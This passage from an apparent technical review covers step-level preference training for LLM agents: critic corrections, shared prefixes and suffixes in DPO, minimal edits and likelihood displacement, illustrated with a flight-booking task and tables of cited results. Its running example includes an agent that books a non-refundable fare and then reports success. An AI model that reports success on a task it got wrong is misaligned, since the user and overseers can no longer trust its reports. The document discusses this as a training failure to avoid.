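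TRAJDEBUG addresses both difficulties. It checks the run step by step, summarizing distant history, and flags a step only if it can quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the text it contradicts. It groups flags that concern the same contradicted text into a single error, so the flight agent's neglect of "refundable" in steps 2 and 3 would count once. The system then checks whether the agent later repaired the error and whether the error affected the outcome, for example through a purchase that the agent can't undo. A language model picks the critical step from the errors that remain. With the same underlying model, this method raised average accuracy over seven sets of runs from 25.7% to 34.1%.

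Rahman and colleagues instead asked six models to find the first error. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The models were often close, though. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7.2%, largely because it judged that most failed runs contained no error.

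Newer models have replaced those in both comparisons and may do better. The judges also weren't given the right answer, which a critic with privileged information would have. Training also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only four billion parameters, on human-labeled runs, and it located errors better than the much larger judges. Most steps in a run are correct, so a model can score well on average by approving everything. To prevent this, their reward for failed runs multiplies the share of correct steps that Scout approves by the share of wrong steps that it catches, so a model that approves every step gets zero for that part of the reward.

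For a preference pair, it matters if the critic misses the faulty step even slightly. If it corrects a later step, it may produce a useful example of recovery, or it may only improve a step taken after the harm was done. If it corrects an earlier step, there is no error to fix, and the corrected version may be no better than the original. Precision seems to matter less for other purposes. Qi and colleagues turned diagnoses into advice and let an agent retry the tasks it had failed. TRAJDEBUG's advice raised the agent's success rate on airline tasks from 78% to 90%, while advice from a model that had simply read the failed run raised it to 88%.

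Some methods rely less on a model's judgement. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to operate a desktop computer, compares each failed run with a successful run of the same or an equivalent task. It selects the first step where the student acted differently from the successful agent even though the computer was in an equivalent state. This comparison could pick out a step where the student did nothing wrong, for example if the successful agent happened to check the baggage rules before filtering.

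### The history in front of the correction

With a single correction, the prefix is the student's own history. The choice becomes harder when the critic rewrites several steps of one run. Suppose that it has corrected step 2 of the flight task and now turns to step 3. The context for the second pair could keep the student's sort, or it could contain the critic's filter:

| History before step 3 | A good step 3 | The student's step 3, "book the first result" |
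|---|---|---|
| Original: a sort, then the unfiltered list | Filter for refundable fares | Wrong |
| Corrected: a filter and a sort, then the refundable fares by price | Book the first result | Right |

Whether a step belongs on the chosen or the rejected side depends on which of two histories precedes it. A critic that rewrites a whole run in one pass can easily confuse the two histories, by writing step 3 as if the agent had already taken the corrected step 2. To avoid this, LEAP prompts the critic to assume that the agent followed its original path up to each step.

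With the original history, the student learns to deal with its own mistakes. The observations are genuine, and the student does reach such states. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far these states lie from an expert's. They ran two students and the expert they had been trained to imitate on ten programming tasks, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the resulting distributions. The gap between student and expert narrowed slightly over about the first ten turns, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, so an expert's history is a poor substitute for the student's own late in a run.

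But the student's history goes out of date. Once the student has learned to filter at step 2, it will rarely face an unfiltered list at step 3, so a pair built on that list prepares it for a rare situation. Lauffer and colleagues note this weakness in their own data and suggest collecting new runs between rounds of training.

The corrected history shows the student what to do once it has avoided the mistake, but the record contains no observation of what the corrected step would have returned. If the dataset keeps the old observation, the agent asks for refundable fares and then sees a list with a non-refundable fare at the top. A student trained on many such histories could learn that filters don't work, or that it needn't read what comes back. To prevent this, the trainer can return the environment to its state before step 2, carry out the correction and record the real result. The student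 should then write a new step 3, because its old one responded to a different list. This means the trainer has to collect a new run from step 2 onward instead of editing the old one.

Some environments cannot return to an earlier state. Xue and colleagues found that their simulated computers did not always behave the same way twice, so after restoring one to the moment before an error, they kept the result only if it matched the original record.

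The prefix must also leave out any help that produced the correction. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated household robots to avoid hazards, such as touching an electrical outlet with wet hands. When a run breaks a safety rule, a critic finds the responsible step and writes short feedback, and the student tries that step again with the feedback in its context. The resulting pair contrasts the new step with the old one, but its context is the history without the feedback. If the feedback stayed in, the student might learn to act safely only when warned. As a realisability check, a second model discards pairs whose better step depends on facts that only the feedback supplied. The new step comes from the student rather than the critic, so it is likely to be one the student could plausibly write.

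Two runs can also supply a pair if they pass through the same state. Verma groups steps by web address, page content and goal, and pairs an action that passed an automatic check with one that failed it in another attempt. The shared prompt contains a screenshot, the page and the goal, but not the steps that led there. This works when the page contains everything relevant. If a checkout page doesn't show which fare is in the basket, "pay now" could be right in one run and wrong in the other. *RTPO* (2026) warns more generally that runs of the same task often reach quite different states by a given turn, so comparing actions at that turn mixes the merit of an action with the effect of its context.

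### Why a shared prefix cancels and a shared suffix does not

It may seem simpler to avoid these choices and pair the whole corrected run with the whole original. The DPO margin shows what that would train. Write

$$\ell(y \mid h) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)}$$

for the log-ratio of a single step. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's steps and of the environment's observations. The observations don't depend on the student's weights, so their probabilities are the same for the student and the reference model and disappear from the ratio. As in the run-level loss in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), what remains is a sum over the agent's steps:

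$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t \ell(y_t^w \mid h_t^w) - \sum_t \ell(y_t^l \mid h_t^l)\right].$$

Now let the rejected run be the original, and let the chosen run be a copy in which only step $k$ has changed, from $y_k$ to $\tilde{y}_k$. For each later step $t$, let $\tilde{h}_t$ be the history $h_t$ with $\tilde{y}_k$ in place of $y_k$. The margin then splits into three parts:

$$m = \beta\Big[\underbrace{\sum_{t<k} \big(\ell(y_t \mid h_t) - \ell(y_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{prefix: } 0} + \underbrace{\ell(\tilde{y}_k \mid h_k) - \ell(y_k \mid h_k)}_{\text{corrected step}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t>k} \big(\ell(y_t \mid \tilde{h}_t) - \ell(y_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{suffix}}\Big].$$

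Before the correction, both runs contain the same steps after the same histories, so their terms cancel whatever the student's weights are. The prefix therefore contributes nothing to the margin or its gradient, and the sensible search in step 1 of the flight task isn't penalized even though it appears in the rejected run. The corrected step contributes exactly the margin of a single-step pair.

After the correction, the steps are still word for word the same, but they follow different histories. The student can assign one probability to "book the first result" after a filter and another after a sort, so these terms don't cancel. In the earlier worked example, the two versions of step 2 had log-ratios of +4 and −3, which gave a margin of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose that the suffix looks like this:

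| Step | Log-ratio after the corrected history | Log-ratio after the original history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: book the first result | +1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4: report success | +0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The margin rises to 0.95 and the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.33. More than a quarter of the margin now comes from uncorrected steps. The pair's weight in the gradient also drops, from 0.33 to 0.28, so the correction has less influence on the next update.

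The behavior those extra terms train is a bigger problem than their size. Training increases them by raising the probability that the agent books the first result after asking for refundable fares, even though the screen shows a non-refundable fare at the top, and that it reports success when the confirmation is for the wrong ticket. Training also lowers the probability of both steps after the original sort, which is desirable here but would be harmful if those steps had been sound. Because the two histories are nearly identical, these opposing effects probably largely cancel out. Any remaining effect trains the student to choose its next step based on the edited step rather than on what the screen shows.

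If the critic has changed several steps, only the steps before the first change cancel out of the margin. Two independent runs of the same task may share no steps beyond the opening. Lee and colleagues point out that the margin then sums differences between steps taken in different contexts.

### What to do with the rest of the run

There are at least five ways to handle the suffix once the critic has corrected step 2:

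| Treatment | What the training data contain after the correction | Does it need a return to an earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old suffix | The unfiltered list, the wrong booking and the false report | No |
| Cut the run there | Nothing | No |
| Let the student continue | The filtered list, then the student's new steps | Yes |
| Let the critic continue | The filtered list, then the critic's steps | Only if the original step has already happened |
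| Train recovery instead | The sort stays in the history, and the correction comes at step 3 | No |

Keeping the original steps after the correction takes the least work. Potato, an annotation tool in which people edit agent runs by hand, does this by default. Its documentation, *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data*, describes an exporter that writes one DPO record per edited run, with the task as the prompt, the whole corrected run as the chosen side and the whole original run as the rejected side. The person editing can change later steps too, but would have to guess what the environment would have returned.

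Keeping the old suffix sometimes does little harm. In Potato's example, a search call with a misspelt argument is followed by a step that opens the first result. Fixing the spelling leaves the second step at least as sensible as before. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) also pairs whole edited runs with the originals, but its edits preserve the final answer. When preference training started from a model trained on the unedited runs, most kinds of edit greatly reduced the cost of running the agent, but one kind pushed the model so far from its usual outputs that training broke down. Preference training preserved accuracy better when it started from a model already trained on the edited runs.

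Ending the trajectory at the correction gives the single-step pair and removes every stale observation. It also suits environments that can't be returned to an earlier state, such as a live website. But the correction is never executed, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The filter might return an empty list, or the critic might have chosen a button that does nothing.

If the student continues from the corrected step, the later steps are consistent with the correction, and the outcome gives some evidence of the correction's value. That evidence is noisy because the student may fail later for an unrelated reason. Pairing the whole new run with the original would again compare later steps that have different histories, so it is safer to use the continuation to judge the correction and then train only on the corrected step.

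In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the student starts a programming task, and the expert takes over at a turn drawn uniformly at random from the first 30 and finishes it. The expert sees the student's history but gets no sign that another model wrote it. Because the expert finishes the run, unit tests can check the result, which isn't possible when an expert supplies only one action at each state, as in DAgger. The trainer keeps the runs that pass and fine-tunes the student only on the expert's part. The switch happens during the run, so there is no need to return the environment to an earlier state or locate an error.

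A student with 32 billion parameters, tested on 500 real software problems, improved more with these mixed runs than with full expert runs alone:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 mixed runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 mixed runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

Fine-tuning on the student's part of each mixed run as well reduced the larger student's result from 40.0% to 31.8%, erasing almost the whole gain, but did not affect a smaller student. SFT needs a mask to avoid imitating the student's opening moves, whereas in a preference pair the shared prefix cancels. Some runs that passed the unit tests still contained long loops, such as reading one file after another 20 times, and leaving them in reduced the larger student's result to 36.4%.

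The timing of the switch made little difference. Lauffer and colleagues trained students on three small sets of equal size, in which the expert took over at turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30. The students solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems, respectively, compared with 31.2% before training. The largest gap between the three is eight problems out of 500, so this is weak evidence for switching late.

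These experiments used SFT, and a mixed run does not contain a rejected step. One could be added by sampling the student's next step at the point of the switch and pairing it with the expert's. But a random switch often comes when the student is doing fine, so the student's step might be as good as the expert's.

The last treatment keeps the student's mistake and corrects what comes next. Xue and colleagues build two kinds of pair around each error. One corrects the faulty step, using a replacement adapted from a successful run or written by another model. The other starts from the state just after the error. Its rejected side is the student carrying on as if nothing had happened, and its chosen side is reasoning that identifies the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. In the flight task, the context for this recovery pair is the sort and the unfiltered list. The rejected step is "book the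 first result", and the chosen step notes the non-refundable fare and applies the filter. The unfiltered list, which is the first observation of the old suffix, would be stale after a corrected step 2, but it is the right context here because this pair keeps the original step 2.

Agents need this skill. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and never noticed the first mistake in 38.5%. Results varied widely by environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests alerted them. Computer-use agents usually noticed the problem but solved only 19% of the tasks, so a preference pair that rewards noticing the error without showing a workable fix may not help them much. When a mistake can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, the best remaining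 step may be to tell the user.

Xue and colleagues applied DPO with their pairs to models already trained on successful runs. Success on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, rose by 3.21 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 3.02 for a 72-billion-parameter one. They report results only for the two kinds of pair combined, so it is unclear how much the recovery pairs contributed.

### What pairing whole runs costs

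Verma's figure of about a 6.5% loss in success rate from pairing whole runs comes from *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which did not measure that effect. *TGPO* trains web agents by merging several runs of a task into a tree wherever the runs reach the same page, scoring each action by signs such as progress towards the goal, and pairing better with worse actions at the same point. On 50 Chinese shopping tasks, this method succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and ordinary DPO in 72.1%, a gap of 6.5 points. But the DPO baseline also used step-level labels from the tree, so the gap reflects other features of the method, such as the greater weight it gives to pairs with a large difference in score.

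Chen and colleagues also trained models with KTO on two kinds of labels. In one version, every step inherited the success or failure of its run, and in the other, the labels came from the tree. Compared with the run-level labels, the step-level labels raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on tasks from 136 websites, and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks. With run-level labels, the model did hardly better on the first set than it had before training (26.8%). One reason is that run-level labels can contradict each other. In the two datasets, 38.71% and 26.95% of the labels conflicted, for example when the same click in the same state was labeled right in a run that succeeded and wrong in a run that failed. These results measure the effect of run-level labels, and the effect of run-level pairs could be larger or smaller.

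Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the household agent completed safely:

| Training | Familiar tasks | Extra objects in the scene | Different target objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SFT on safe runs | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO on whole runs | 0.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| Single-step pairs | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |

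In one task, the agent had to wipe a dirty plate and then put a peach on it. The agent trained on whole runs finished without wiping the plate. The SFT agent wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach without ending the task, while the agent trained on single-step pairs completed the task properly. Training on single-step pairs did much better than training on whole runs in every column, but only slightly better than SFT. The rates for familiar tasks look like multiples of 1/32, so the lead over SFT there may be two tasks.

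The penalty for using whole-run pairs probably depends on how much the runs differ. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) paired phone-agent runs that both completed the task but treated the user's privacy differently. With DPO, the agent scored 31.94 for compliance with the user's privacy preferences. Giving more weight to the steps that involved privacy raised the score to 38.93. Also ignoring the blank steps added to make the runs equally long raised it to 46.22. That last gain partly corrects a problem the blank steps introduced, since DPO can compare runs of different lengths without them.

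*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) concentrates the penalty on the key mistakes in a failed run and barely penalizes the other steps. This produced a smaller margin between chosen and rejected runs than DPO did, but the agent performed better, so a wider margin isn't a sign of better training in these comparisons. Part of DPO's larger margin may have come from making sound steps less likely.

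Single-step pairs are not always better, as Song and colleagues found when they tested them on WebShop. Comparing runs at a single step removes the irrelevant differences between them, but the result then depends entirely on whether that step is labeled correctly.

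## What training learns from two versions that differ by an edit

Pairing two versions of a single step leaves out everything the student did elsewhere in the run, but the versions can still differ in ways unrelated to the mistake. In the flight task, the critic may add the missing filter and also write longer sentences, repeat the user's request and sound more confident. The pair has one label for all these changes, and DPO can widen the margin between the versions by favoring any of them.

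### Minimal edits

A minimal edit is a correction that repairs the step and changes as little else as possible. If $G(h_k)$ is the set of acceptable steps after the history $h_k$, and $d$ measures the distance between two texts, the minimal edit of the student's step $y_k$ is

$$\tilde{y}_k = \arg\min_{y \in G(h_k)} d(y, y_k).$$

Suppose the booking site takes its settings in one command. The student writes `show fares=all order=price`, and the critic changes "all" to "refundable". Only one word differs, so the preference is almost certainly about that word. A small edit can still be important, since one wrong digit in a travel date can ruin a booking. Some mistakes also need a large edit. In step 3, "book the first result" shares almost nothing with "filter for refundable fares", so even the closest acceptable step replaces the whole action.

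*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by controlling what else differed within a pair. In one task, a model had to write a letter a given number of times, in capitals or lower case. The rejected answer was always in lower case with the wrong count. The chosen answer had the right count, in lower case for some pairs and in capitals for others. A model trained on the pairs with capitals soon learned to use capitals, but it did not learn to count as well as one trained on the lower-case pairs. In another task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences. Training improved the model when the chosen answer kept the rejected story and restored a missing sentence, but made it worse when the two answers told different stories.

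The effect also appeared outside these artificial tasks, though it was smaller. Cheng and colleagues had a model refine its own failed answers and trained it on the results with DPO. Over three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 77.9% to 81.8%. Leaving out the refined pairs lowered the two IFEval scores they compared by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

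### CLAIR and its baselines

The best-known method of this kind is CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The student answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of it intact. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the student's original the rejected one. These pairs have the same structure as correction pairs, though they contain single answers rather than agent steps.

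The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the revisions. For comparison, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- On-policy judge: the student writes two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
- Off-policy judge: other models write both answers, and a judge ranks them.
- Stronger Preferred: GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer from scratch, which counts as better than the student's.

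Stronger Preferred is the most informative baseline because its chosen answers come from the same strong model as CLAIR's but are not edits of the student's answers.

CLAIR's edits were large, though its pairs differed less than the pairs it was compared with. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, against 39% for two answers by the student and 24% for Stronger Preferred. The average revision was more than 1,100 character edits from the original. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a miscount of Parisian restaurants but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

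Alongside CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each side should move. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses multiplied by $\beta$. The two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

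APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen response is better than what the student normally writes. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both, the rejected one more. It suits a student that already writes better than the chosen responses, as was the case with the off-policy pairs, where a model weaker than the student had written about 80% of the chosen responses.

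The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The student started at 41.45%. Each figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints. The SFT column is for training on the chosen answers alone.

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy judge | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
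| Off-policy judge | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers were better than its revisions as examples to imitate, but far worse as one side of a preference pair. This is good evidence for using edits, because the same model wrote both. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add that the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers changed in very similar ways during training on the two datasets, so they did not indicate which dataset provided useful training.

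CLAIR's lead over the student's own judged answers is less certain. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates every method's result. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points. On a later version of the test, the best gains with APO-zero were close, at +5.95 for CLAIR and +5.35 for the on-policy judge dataset. The on-policy judge dataset did better on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers.

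Plain DPO's result in the first row is puzzling. It gained only about half a point from the same pairs that gave APO-zero its best result, and its average score across checkpoints was 1.68 points below the starting score.

### How the chosen version can lose probability

Likelihood displacement can affect both versions of a step at once. Take a pair with these log-probabilities before and after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$:

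| | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's version (chosen) | −20 | −21 | −1 |
| Student's version (rejected) | −12 | −18 | −6 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (-1 - (-6)) = 0.5$, so the loss falls from $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The loss improves even though both versions have become less likely. The critic's version is 37% as likely as it was, and the student's about 1/400 as likely. The lost probability must have gone to other steps, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any good.

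*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines displacement over a whole dataset as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. The paper calls displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In the flight task, a shift towards "sort by price, then filter for refundable fares" would be benign, but a shift towards booking immediately would not be.

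### Why similar versions are prone to it

Training doesn't adjust the two log-probabilities separately, because both depend on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO update changes the chosen log-probability by approximately

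$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid h) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\right),$$

where $C$ is positive. The first term is the intended push upwards. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected version down, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it exceeds the first term, the chosen version loses probability. Versions that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients, so a minimal edit makes this more likely.

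In 2024, Pal and colleagues linked the problem to pairs with a small edit distance and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive. Yuan and colleagues extended that analysis to each token of a pair that differs in a single word. In the booking command, the words before the edit cancel, as any shared prefix does. The edited word, "refundable", gains probability, but the shared words after it, "order=price", can lose probability in both versions.

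The last effect comes from the way language models turn scores into probabilities. Training pushes a word's score up or down in proportion to one minus the word's probability. Suppose that "price" has a probability of 0.9 after the critic's wording and 0.8 after the student's. The chosen side then pushes its score up by 0.1, and the rejected side pushes it down by 0.2. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the score falls overall. A longer shared ending has more of these decreases, and together they can outweigh the gain on the edited word. This argument depends on the ending being more likely after the chosen word, which Pal and colleagues also assumed. If the critic's wording makes the ending harder for the student to predict, the effect can reverse.

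Yuan and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the chosen answer more likely when the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both answers ended in the same phrase. The longer the shared phrase, the more the chosen answer's probability fell. A critic that rewrites one argument early in a long tool call also produces two versions that differ near the start and end in the same text.

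### Similar text and similar representations

A count of changed characters turns out to be a poor predictor of displacement. Razin and colleagues derived a score from the vectors that the model computes as it reads each response, called hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the positions of the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

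$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the rejected response overlaps strongly with the chosen one, relative to the chosen response's size. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, the chosen responses fell further in probability when the group's score was higher. Groups sorted by edit distance showed no such pattern.

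This is compatible with the result for single-word edits. UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers that different models wrote independently, so even its closest pairs may differ much more than two versions of a tool call. *DPO-Shift*, a 2025 follow-up, reports large falls in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses after DPO, and also links the problem to similarity of meaning between them.

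Training a model to prefer one of two similar responses can make the preferred response much less likely. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of these requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

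The two sides of those refusal pairs were similar in both quality and meaning, but the two sides of a correction pair can differ in either. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the quality ratings of their two sides. DPO worked worse on groups of 5,000 pairs as that difference shrank. Changing "all" to "refundable" makes a small difference to the text but a large one to the result, so a filter on text similarity would probably remove that pair, while a filter that discards pairs with nearly equal ratings might not.

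### Displacement in agents

Catastrophic displacement may be a particular risk for agents because often only a few actions at a given step are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO lowered performance.

There is some direct evidence from tool use. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, built 161 pairs from the points where successful and failed customer-service runs took different actions. The agent was a nine-billion-parameter model, tested on τ²-bench. Three of Tang's 16 training configurations gave these results, where a positive chosen reward means that the chosen actions became likelier than under the reference model:

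| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | Better on airline, retail and banking tasks |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

The agent with the widest margin was among the worst. The share of pairs in the right order couldn't be used to identify the damaged agents either, since it was between 91% and 94% in all three configurations. Tang concludes that the sign of the chosen reward was the most useful signal for picking a checkpoint. However, the two damaged agents also trained for longer, so displacement may have been a symptom of overtraining rather than the cause of the damage. The pairs and the tests also came from the same set of tasks.

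These pairs were not minimal edits. Tang discarded any pair found by aligning two runs message by message if its two actions were more than 80% similar as text. This filter removes near-duplicates, but it would also remove many one-word corrections of a tool call.

### Adding an SFT term on the chosen side

The most common remedy rewards the chosen version for being likely in its own right:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid h).$$

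The extra term is the SFT loss on the critic's version, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.219 while the chosen log-probability fell by 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weighted SFT term rises by 0.5, so the total loss rises by 0.281 instead of falling.

The strength of the SFT term depends on whether the trainer averages it over the tokens of the response, as some do. If the critic's version has 20 tokens, averaging means the term in the example rises by only 0.025, and the total loss still falls. By the formula of Yuan and colleagues, DPO starts by pushing the chosen side up and the rejected side down with equal strength, $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Without averaging, the SFT term adds 0.5 to the upward push, making it 11 times as strong as the downward one. With averaging, it adds 0.025, making the upward push 1.5 times as strong, which may not be enough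 for two very similar versions.

DPO-Positive applies its penalty only when the chosen version has fallen below its original probability. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the two log-ratios, the margin becomes

$$\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_w).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the margin in the example falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.974. When the chosen version is at least as likely as it was at the start of training, the penalty is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

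APO-zero shifts the balance more gradually. Its push on each side fades as that side moves away from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, once the rejected log-ratio has reached −30, the push on that side is less than a fifth as strong as the push on a chosen version that hasn't moved. This may help explain why APO-zero gained so much more from CLAIR's pairs than DPO did, although it pushes the chosen version's probability up without guaranteeing that it rises.

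In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, Yuan and colleagues found that losses with an explicit term for the chosen response, including DPO-Positive, consistently raised that response's log-probability. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term kept the refusal rate from falling, but filtering out similar pairs raised it further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but it did not test whether they would have become less likely without the term.

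Another option is to use SFT alone for difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues applied DPO to pairs with a clear difference in quality, then SFT to the chosen side of the 7,387 pairs with almost none. This did better than DPO on three tests with language-model judges. Researchers have also changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, which reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard tests. The paper identifies a condition that a loss must satisfy to resist displacement, but doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient. New losses in general warrant caution, since *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

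An SFT term also makes the student imitate the critic more closely, including the critic's style and any facts the student could not have known, so it helps only if the correction is worth imitating.

### Correctness or brevity

Even when training does raise the chosen version, it may do so for an unintended reason. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* offers a good test, because its pairs differ in length but not in their final answer. It edits records of agents that answer questions about images with the help of search tools. GPT-5.4 first marks which rounds of a run supplied facts that later rounds used, where a round is a step and its observation. The edits are then mostly mechanical:

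- Pruning removes rounds whose results no later round used.
- Strict merging also combines rounds that drew on the same earlier rounds and fed the same later ones.
- Relaxed merging requires only the same earlier rounds.

In a variant of each kind of merging, a model rewrites the combined reasoning as one passage. In the baseline, a language model reads the run without the dependency map and decides which rounds to delete.

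In each pair, the edited run was the chosen one. In one DPO recipe, training on every dataset started from the same 30-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 6,196 unedited runs. That model averaged 48.35% accuracy over four benchmarks and used 20,900 tokens per question. The table shows DPO's effect on this model, including percentage-point changes on two of the benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard knowledge questions, and MMSearch, which tests searching with images and text.

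| Edit | Pairs | Average accuracy | HLE | MMSearch | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 986 | 47.20% | +3.0 | −9.9 | 4,800 |
| Strict merging | 1,175 | 48.88% | +2.7 | −5.3 | 4,500 |
| Strict merging, rewritten | 1,175 | 46.08% | +3.0 | −11.1 | 4,600 |
| Relaxed merging | 1,322 | 47.16% | +3.3 | −6.4 | 4,700 |
| Relaxed merging, rewritten | 1,322 | 46.95% | +1.5 | −4.1 | 4,000 |
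| Deletion by a language model | 4,446 | Training diverged | – | – | – |

The agents used 77–81% fewer tokens, while average accuracy rose slightly for one dataset and fell for four. The run that diverged had the most pairs and the most aggressive edits, which sometimes deleted a fact that the final answer relied on. All the runs included an SFT term on the chosen side, with a weight of 0.5, or 0.7 for pruning, but this did not prevent the divergence.

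When DPO started instead from a model already fine-tuned on the edited runs, tokens fell less. The pairs with deleted rounds no longer broke training, and they raised average accuracy by 1.6 points to about 45.9%, still below that of the model trained on the unedited runs. With relaxed merging, the MMSearch score rose by 2.3 points instead of falling.

The agent seems to have learned brevity from these pairs far more than correctness. Pruning shortened the runs it was tested on by only 16%, but DPO on the resulting pairs shortened the agent's own runs by 77%. The agent apparently learned a general preference for doing less, not just to skip useless rounds. The drops in accuracy on MMSearch fit this explanation, since an agent that stops searching early will sometimes miss the answer. But MMSearch has only 171 questions, so the drops amount to between 7 and 19 answers. Some of the reduction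 in length may also be a real improvement, if the agent spent less time in endless loops. Fine-tuning on the pruned runs without DPO gave the best average accuracy, 50.04%, at 14,700 tokens per question.

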